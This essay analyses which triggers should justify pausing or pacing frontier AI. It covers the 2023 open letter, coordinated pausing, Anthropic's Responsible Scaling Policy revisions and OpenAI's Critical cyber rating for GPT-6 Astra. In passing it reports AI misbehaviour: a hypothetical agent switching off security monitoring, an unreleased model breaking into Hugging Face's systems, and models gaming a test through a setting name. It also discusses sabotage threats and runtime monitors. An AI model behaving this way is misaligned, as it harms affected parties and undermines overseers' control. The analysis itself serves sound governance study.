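# Which triggers should justify slowing frontier AI, and who decides the list

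## What a trigger for slowing AI consists of

Frontier AI is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those that their developers have not released. A small number of companies build them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them. Many researchers think that some of these models, now or soon, could do very serious harm, and since 2023 companies, legislators and campaigners have proposed conditions under which the work should slow down or stop. A trigger is a condition of this kind. A complete one has five parts:

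- a quantity that somebody measures, such as the share of test computer networks that a model can break into without help;
- a threshold, meaning the level of that quantity that counts (half of the networks, say);
- a judge, who decides whether the model has reached the threshold, and who might be the developer's own staff, a hired auditor or a government agency;
- a required response, which could be as mild as keeping the model from customers or as drastic as shutting down its training;
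- an exit condition, which has to hold before the slowdown ends, for instance that new safeguards block the same attacks when testers try them again.

Proposals often specify only some parts of a trigger. If a proposal does not say who judges whether the trigger has been met, the developer can argue that its model has not quite reached it. If the trigger has no exit condition, people would have to accept a halt without knowing whether it will last weeks or decades.

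The response can be a pause or pacing. A pause halts a defined activity, such as training or releasing models above a certain level. Pacing lets the activity continue but limits how fast capabilities advance. Examples would be a cap on the yearly growth of computing power for new models, or a waiting period like Anthropic's, during which a company may not use a new model to develop its successors. Pacing requires more measurement than a pause, because someone has to track how fast capabilities are advancing as well as their current level.

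### Four families of reasons

What a trigger should measure depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. One source of harm is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend. For example, an AI agent asked to make a company's computers run faster might switch off the security monitoring because the monitoring uses processing time. In the extreme case, which researchers call loss of control, very capable systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them.

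Security covers the theft of models and their dangerous misuse. A spy who copies the file of numbers that makes up a trained model has the model and can remove its developer's restrictions. Another category is concentration of power. A ruler who uses AI systems as soldiers, police and clerks no longer needs the cooperation of the people who used to do those jobs, which removes one of the ordinary checks on rulers. Wider social harms cover most of the rest, such as an insurer replacing its office staff within a year in a town that cannot offer them other work for ten years.

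A list of triggers drawn up with one kind of risk in mind can miss the others entirely. A test of hacking skill, for example, will not detect a collapse in office jobs. Slowing AI to reduce one risk can also increase another. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, warns in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that many international schemes for restraining AI would themselves concentrate power, because somebody has to run them. Risks such as bioweapons and mass unemployment are simpler in this respect, and Carlsmith guesses that counting them strengthens the case for slowing.

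### The 2023 letter and coordinated pausing

The best-known early trigger appeared in March 2023 in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, but the pause never happened. Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, an interview broadcast about seven months later, starts from that fact.

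The letter is clear about the response but vague about nearly everything else a trigger needs. It doesn't specify how to measure "powerful", whether by computing power, test scores or something else, or who should judge whether a system crosses the line. The pause would last at least six months, during which labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditing, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter doesn't specify what should happen if the protocols weren't ready after six months. A threshold tied to one model also becomes outdated. GPT-4 marked the frontier in March 2023, but within a few years the same wording would have covered every serious new model.

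By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) asks for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. The ban has no minimum term but has two exit conditions: broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support.

A more fully worked design came out six months after the 2023 letter, from two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, tied the halt to test results instead of to a named model. Their scheme has five steps:

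1. Testers examine each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and halt their own work on similar models.
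4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold.

The scheme would apply again each time a model failed. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who does the judging.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
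| Voluntary pausing | Developers, third parties or both | Nobody; only public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

They rank voluntary pausing last. A developer that tests its own models can, deliberately or not, run the tests in a way that keeps the models below the threshold. An agreement among competitors to stop work might also break antitrust law. For practical purposes, they favour the mutual auditor, though they doubt that companies would readily give one organisation the power to cost them billions of dollars. If several auditors shared the job, a developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch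 up.

Alaga and Schuett call the danger threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme, and they decline to propose one. The threshold should be very high because pausing is so intrusive, but not so high that a dangerous model falls below it, since the purpose is to prevent severe harm. They do suggest that the bar for resuming might be higher than the bar for stopping, with harder and more varied tests, and that whoever decides will need some discretion. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but the difficulty is deciding which capabilities are dangerous enough.

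### What a trigger depends on

A well-drafted trigger can still fail, and a simple model from Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, helps to show how. For any developer, imagine two points on a scale of AI capability. The capability frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range reaches up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, and that depends on three factors:

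- safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, which extends the range;
- risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given kind of development is, which locates both the frontier and the edge of the range;
- capability restraint, the ability to steer or hold back development where safety requires it.

Carlsmith compares AI development to an expedition into a dark cave. Slime covers parts of the cave and gives off poison gas if anyone touches it. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight (risk evaluation). They also need the self-control to wait until the way is clear (capability restraint).

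A trigger's quantity, threshold and judge are only as good as the tests they rely on. If tests cannot tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, it hardly matters where the threshold is. The required response also needs somebody able to stop, which is difficult when several companies are competing. A company with a lead over its rivals can use the time for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only until the rivals catch up. A company that stops without a lead falls behind, and the rivals who carry on pose the same risk as before. This is why Alaga and Schuett wanted everyone to stop together.

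Unless safety researchers learn how to make the next model safe during a halt, the halt will end only when people tire of maintaining it. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which blocks further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe enough, and thinks a workable regime probably needs both, along with room for safety research in the meantime. On this view, instead of one long pause, there would be standards that apply again at each new level of capability. Developers would have a way to meet them, perhaps through a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use). Such a regime is harder to set up than a plain ban. For example, countries that jointly approved new models might have to show each other their algorithms, which they would be reluctant to do.

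### Why the threshold must sit below the danger

A threshold set at the point where a model becomes dangerous comes too late if safeguards take time to build and capabilities keep growing in the meantime.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capability doubles every four months and the safeguards against it take six months to build. The capability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in that time. A developer that starts on the safeguards when its model reaches the dangerous level will finish them when the model is at about 2.8 times that level. To have them ready in time, it must start at about 35% (1/2.8) of the dangerous level. In general, if safeguards take L months and the capability doubles every d months, the threshold should be 2^(−L/d) of the dangerous level.

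The threshold is sensitive to both the doubling time and the delay. If the doubling time falls to two months, the capability grows eightfold in the same six months and the threshold drops to 12.5%. Delay in testing lowers the threshold just as delay in building does. If tests run only every three months, a model may cross the line just after a test, so the total delay can reach nine months and the threshold falls to about 21%. If the tests bring out only two thirds of what the model can do, the original 35% threshold corresponds to a measured score of about 24%.

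These figures assume that development continues while the safeguards are being built. If the trigger stops training immediately, growth stops too, and the margin has to cover only the gap between tests. With three months between tests, that puts the threshold at about 59%. A drastic response can therefore be triggered later than a mild one, at least if rivals stop too. In practice, nobody has a scale on which a model is 35% of the way to helping with a bioweapon, and abilities can arrive in jumps. Both are reasons for a wider margin, though neither determines how much wider it should be.

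### False alarms and missed alarms

Lowering the threshold widens the margin, but it also causes more false alarms, which slow down models that would have done no harm. An alarm is missed when a dangerous model triggers a slowdown too late or not at all. With a given set of tests, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires better tests.

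The right balance between missed alarms and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and suppose that slowing down would avert it. Slowing is then justified, on average, when p times the harm of a missed alarm exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of a false one. The break-even probability is 1% if a missed alarm is 99 times as harmful as a false one, and 50% if the two are equally harmful. People who agree about the evidence can therefore want very different triggers because they weigh these harms differently.

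One reason to worry about missed alarms is that proof of danger may not come before the danger does. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. At that probability, a halt is nearly justified even under a rule that treats missed alarms and false alarms as equally bad.

Katja Grace argued for taking a slowdown seriously in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she calls the stakes of regulating too much "minuscule" beside those of regulating too little. She adds that badly designed rules will very often just slow things down by accident, so the harm from them would also be comparatively small. She doesn't expect a halt to become permanent, because people will not forget about AI if it is as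 valuable as its supporters believe. She compares those who worry that it would to a person on fire who refuses to let you put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

Three weeks later, wolajacy (2026) argued the opposite on the forum LessWrong. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* claims that never building superintelligence would be worse than running even a moderate risk of extinction, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies". In wolajacy's account, long-run progress comes from Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, but current progress comes mostly from a huge growth in investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. If that momentum were broken, restarting would be difficult, so a pause would probably turn into an "AI winter", a long period in which money and interest drain away.

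Much of this disagreement is about whether a halt can be undone. The investment argument makes a slow restart quite believable, but it doesn't show that a halt would be permanent. Even according to the post, Moore's law would keep making the attempt cheaper. On the other hand, the 2023 letter cited human cloning as one precedent for a successful pause, and countries that banned reproductive cloning have shown little sign of reversing the bans. Cloning never promised profits close to those of AI, which is a reason to side with Grace here, though not a decisive one.

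If a halt can be undone, its main harm is delay, which Carlsmith estimates with rough numbers. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Assuming safe superintelligence would remove both, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on whether one counts the survival of civilisation or the deaths of people now alive. Carlsmith thinks that would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. In 2026, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, reached a shorter limit of a few years at most, starting once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe.

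Carlsmith's calculation also bears on exit conditions. Whether a pause is worth continuing depends on how fast the risk is still falling, so requiring formal proof of safety, or near unanimity among scientists, could prolong a pause long after it had stopped being worthwhile. But the calculation is for an idealised world, in which people can start and end a slowdown rationally and with few side effects. If wolajacy is right about the markets, the harm from a false alarm goes far beyond a few years of delay, and a trigger that doesn't specify how work resumes makes that harm more likely.

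## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the pause clause it dropped

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, six months after the open letter. It was an early frontier safety policy, a set of published company rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Unlike the letter, the policy had all five parts of a trigger.

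The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale loosely based on the one that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level specified a set of capabilities and the safeguards that a model with those capabilities needed. Anthropic's own staff tested for the capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready. Work could resume once the safeguards were in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summed up the original pledge as one "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

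Two kinds of capability could move a model up to ASL-3, the first level above the models of the time. One was substantial help with catastrophic misuse, such as making biological weapons. The other was autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help.

The policy also had a safety margin of the kind described earlier, a sixfold buffer for further scaling. Anthropic was to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months.

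In October 2024, a year after adopting the buffer, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. The company judged that these lapses had not made its models much less safe. It then dropped the buffer, because the science of testing could not support a precise figure, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

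In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to need ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had them ready, so the pause clause did not apply. Anthropic later removed the clause, which had never stopped a model.

### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. In it, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separated what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide recommendations it wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Four thresholds remain:

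- a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons of known kinds;
- a model can help expert-backed teams to make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19;
- people rely on AI systems so heavily, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely;
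- AI systems can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself.

At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. For automated research, that would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels the research organisation RAND has defined for protecting models from theft, as well as controls that even the developer's chief executive could not get around. Anthropic's own plan at the same threshold is more modest. The company will run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for problems, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish what it finds. It makes no guarantee about how safe such AI would be.

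The list covers only some catastrophic risks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found it odd that hacking was still missing from the core threats in August 2026. The policy does not cover unemployment or other gradual social harms, though Anthropic addresses some of them elsewhere.

Two kinds of document now serve much of the pause clause's intended purpose. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments". One goal from February 2026 was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's restrictions) at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. That goal was at least specific enough for people to tell whether Anthropic had met it. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier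 Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes another goal, which is to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In them, Anthropic must state whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, whether it meets its own industry-wide recommendation for that threshold, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide how development should proceed. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that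 rivals would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, must also approve the report. Anthropic may therefore continue with additional internal approval where the old policy would have required a pause.

### The same model in different markets

An appendix to the policy lists two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay. Both involve a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. A model that crosses only a weapons threshold triggers neither promise.

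If Anthropic has built a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, what it must do next depends on its competitors.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Must it delay? | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Yes | A strong argument that the risk is contained, or the loss of a significant lead |
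| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one can show that the risk is contained | Yes | Anthropic matches or exceeds their level of risk reduction |
| One of them has such a model and cannot show that it is safe | No | |
| Too little to tell | Only if Anthropic's best judgement puts it in one of the first two rows | |

The model and the danger are the same in every row, and under the 2023 policy Anthropic would have stopped in all of them. The current policy makes a rule of what Carlsmith calls burning a lead. A delay that begins because Anthropic is ahead lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so it can end on the day a rival announces a similar model, even though Anthropic's own model is no safer.

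The burden of proof has also moved, because Anthropic now has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about other companies. Those companies have often not released the most relevant models. Outsiders would know even less than Anthropic, which concedes that it will often lack the information and have to use its judgement.

The requirement that all relevant rivals be safe is hard to meet. If there are five rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to show strong safety, the chance that all five can is about 33% (0.8^5). One careless developer would release Anthropic from its promise, along with every other company that adopted the same rule. OpenAI's policy also has a clause about rivals. Companies with such clauses might all carry on even if each would stop if the others did, because none has good enough evidence about the others. Anthropic hopes to avoid this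 by getting developers to demonstrate their safety measures in ways others can check. That could work, but it requires disclosures that companies have so far been reluctant to make.

Readers of version 3.0 wondered whether Anthropic would pause only in these circumstances. In April 2026 the company added that it would also "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. It was already free to do so, so the addition gives outsiders nothing to hold the company to. On November 30 Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

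### Whether stopping alone makes things worse

One of Anthropic's two main reasons for the change is that its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. In February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the existing threshold for AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Capabilities had grown gradually, and no single test result marked the point where a model became dangerous.

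It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, which is a reason for better tests or a wider margin. It is not a reason for a company to continue after concluding that a model has crossed it. Before Anthropic rewrote the policy, it had found a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

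The other reason does concern the pause itself. The company argues that if one developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

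Whether that is right depends on how much influence a careful company has over the others. Let a be the risk of catastrophe from its own models and R the combined risk from everyone else's, both small enough to add together. If the company stops, a disappears, but R may grow by a fraction f, because customers and researchers move to less careful rivals and nobody sets those rivals a good example. Stopping makes the world less safe only if fR is greater than a.

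If R is 6% and the company's own models add only 0.2%, stopping backfires as soon as it makes the rivals just over 3% more dangerous, which is easy to believe. If its models add 2%, stopping backfires only when it makes the rivals more than 33% more dangerous, which is much harder to believe. So the argument is strong for a company whose models are far safer than its rivals'. But a pause clause takes effect when a company has found that its safeguards are not good enough for its own model, and at that point the risk its model adds is probably not small.

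The calculation leaves out factors on both sides. A company that stops can keep studying the models it already has, though with less money. If it was the leader, its rivals lose a target to chase and a source of techniques to copy, so f could even be negative. A public halt by a leading developer might also persuade governments to act, which Anthropic says it wants. But a halt that rivals ignored could convince people that halts are useless. Anthropic says that stopping alone "could" leave the world less safe, which seems about right. Kaplan's claim that it would help nobody is stronger than the argument supports.

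### A promise that its author can rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has had nine versions in less than three years, five of them in 2026. The changelog in the current version, 3.4 (2026), describes each version.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sets safety levels, with a pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Turns autonomous replication from a trigger into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing; adds a threshold for AI research; drops the sixfold buffer |
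| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; drops the commitment to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stops requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the pause with the conditions about competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the automated-research threshold; states that Anthropic may pause in other cases |
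| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Ties the new-weapons threshold to models that can stand in for one of a small number of leading specialists |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the automated-research threshold; gives the full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Critics reply to Anthropic's reasons that a promise is not a constraint if the company can rewrite it when it starts to bind. The EA Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* made this complaint in May 2025, on the day news broke that Claude Opus 4 would need ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had loosened the security standard for that level about a week earlier. The company also replaced a three-month deadline with a six-month one after missing it, and rewrote the whole policy two weeks after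 admitting that it could no longer easily rule out having crossed a threshold.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. For example, it excluded insiders from the ASL-3 standard because the danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a jailbreak is more likely to lead to that than theft by an employee. The changes of April 2026 gave the trust more power to check the company. But a company can nearly always find a decent reason to relax a rule that has become burdensome, so good reasons are not enough to establish whether the rule was ever a constraint.

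Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic partly accepts the point. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, he writes that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. People had nonetheless come to think of the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". On this account, version 3.0 made explicit a condition about competitors that had always applied. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means that the 2023 pause clause was weaker than most readers believed.

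GovAI sees some merit in the change, since an honest statement of intent is better than a commitment the company would not keep. But it worries that other developers will weaken their own policies in response, and it notes that the new system relies heavily on Anthropic's reports about itself.

Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. It would be easy to write a firmer rule, under which amendments that loosen a trigger would need the trust's consent or take effect only after several months. Anthropic would still judge its own models, but it could not relax a threshold in the week a model reached it.

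### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

The automated-research threshold could be read in more than one way. In version 3.0 the working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Since April the policy has specified that this means progress in AI capabilities, not researcher productivity. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold growth. Doubling every researcher's productivity would probably achieve much less.

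Version 3.4 offers two ways to meet the threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the company observes or expects a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models that then do the same, and admits that this has been hard to define.

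METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's first report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its finding that the risk was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

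A reader without METR's access cannot settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but it is awkward for this trigger, which relies on the same evidence to justify slowing down.

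Anthropic was by then preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to describe its risks to investors. On November 2 it added a warning to its filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic: We May Imminently Cross Our Own Red Line* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026) noted that the company also said it might rewrite the policy. Zinner reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and assessed that this model had probably not crossed the threshold. Anthropic did not indicate in the filing which future models it had in mind or when it expected them.

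Anthropic narrowed the definition in July but still declared four months later that it had met it, based on a forecast and without waiting for proof, which counts against the most cynical view of the amendments. But the declaration did not oblige it to stop anything. The promise made for a company in the lead applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no other developer, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, will soon have a comparable model, and it is hard to see where it could get that evidence. The plan for more security research, logging, alignment assessments and outside review applies instead, and the company had already begun to carry it out. Under the old pause clause, the same announcement could have halted Anthropic's training, which would have given the company a strong reason to find the evidence inconclusive. Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, still listed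 version 3.4 as current.

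## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI still has a rule of the kind that Anthropic dropped. Its policy calls for halting development when a model reaches the top capability level, "Critical", and the company hasn't yet specified suitable safeguards. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in hacking, its first Critical rating for any model. It released the model two days later.

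The rule is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI published version 1 in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI does not seem to have published it by early December, so the company should be judged by version 2.

### Three capabilities, two levels

The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm. A model at the High level makes a known danger significantly worse, while one at the Critical level creates a kind of danger that has no ready precedent.

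| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known weapons | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help when connected to lab equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Attacks well-protected systems in new ways without human help |
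| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher would have in 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

A model meets the full Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of any severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human guidance. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

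A High rating means that OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases the model, and must protect the model from theft while developing it. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. Until the company has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard, it is supposed to "halt further development". The 2025 document gives pages of examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models yet and expected to update the framework before it had one.

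The speed test for self-improvement would take effect late. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm that a fivefold speed-up was lasting, its models would by then have made as much progress as they would in 15 months at the 2024 rate. OpenAI calls the speed test a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research scientist, which is harder to measure.

### Who decides

OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can ask for a closer investigation, for example by outside experts. It then makes an overall judgement about the model's level, which no single score determines. It also assesses the safeguards and recommends whether to go ahead.

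The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can act without consulting it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and only the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework follow the same procedure, so the chief executive can move a threshold as well as decide that a model is below it or that the model's safeguards are good enough. Outside testers take part when OpenAI thinks a case warrants it.

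The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team behind this process, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said version 2 had stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, judged the new version clearly better but not much of a commitment, because it generally didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. This omission matters most at the Critical level, for which OpenAI had not written examples.

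### How Astra came to be Critical

OpenAI released its first model with a High cyber rating in February 2026. Six months later, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both.

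This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but it less clearly meets the definition's exact wording. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and the framework doesn't specify how many would be. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. It also tightened security as soon as it could not rule out the rating, which was sensible given how vague the threshold is.

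The biology ratings rely more on numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, describes four tests for the Critical level, with provisional pass marks that OpenAI set after consulting outside experts. Astra fell short on all four, so OpenAI kept it at High. On one test, which asks a model to predict how well variants of a virus shell will assemble, Astra's predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the pass mark of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529. Such figures at least let readers see how close Astra came and whether OpenAI's models are getting closer. But the tests can be flawed, and OpenAI retired an older one partly because some versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a software setting.

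OpenAI rated Astra below even the High level for AI self-improvement. That is a little surprising, because High requires only the equivalent of giving each researcher a good engineering assistant, and Astra can find new flaws in a browser by itself. Two months later, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for automated research. The companies define their thresholds differently, so both findings can be right, but outsiders have little way of checking either.

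### What OpenAI halted

Shortly before the Critical rating, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI slowed its work in response to both events, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the framework caused. The main work it halted was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

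| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| August 7 | Paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| August 18 | Reported that its largest planned training run was on hold and that much other work remained paused |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run, while holding back some smaller experiments |
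| September 1 | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra |

The restrictions added substantial overhead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models as they work and adds roughly 20% to the computing power those models use. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also isolated risky work from the internet and required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

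But OpenAI halted only part of Astra's training and testing. The rest already met the new requirements and continued. OpenAI could defend this under a literal reading of the framework, which requires a halt only until the company has "specified" a Critical standard. If the controls it announced on August 7 were that standard, any duty to halt ended the same day it began. The duty may not have begun at all, because OpenAI had found at that point only that a Critical rating was possible.

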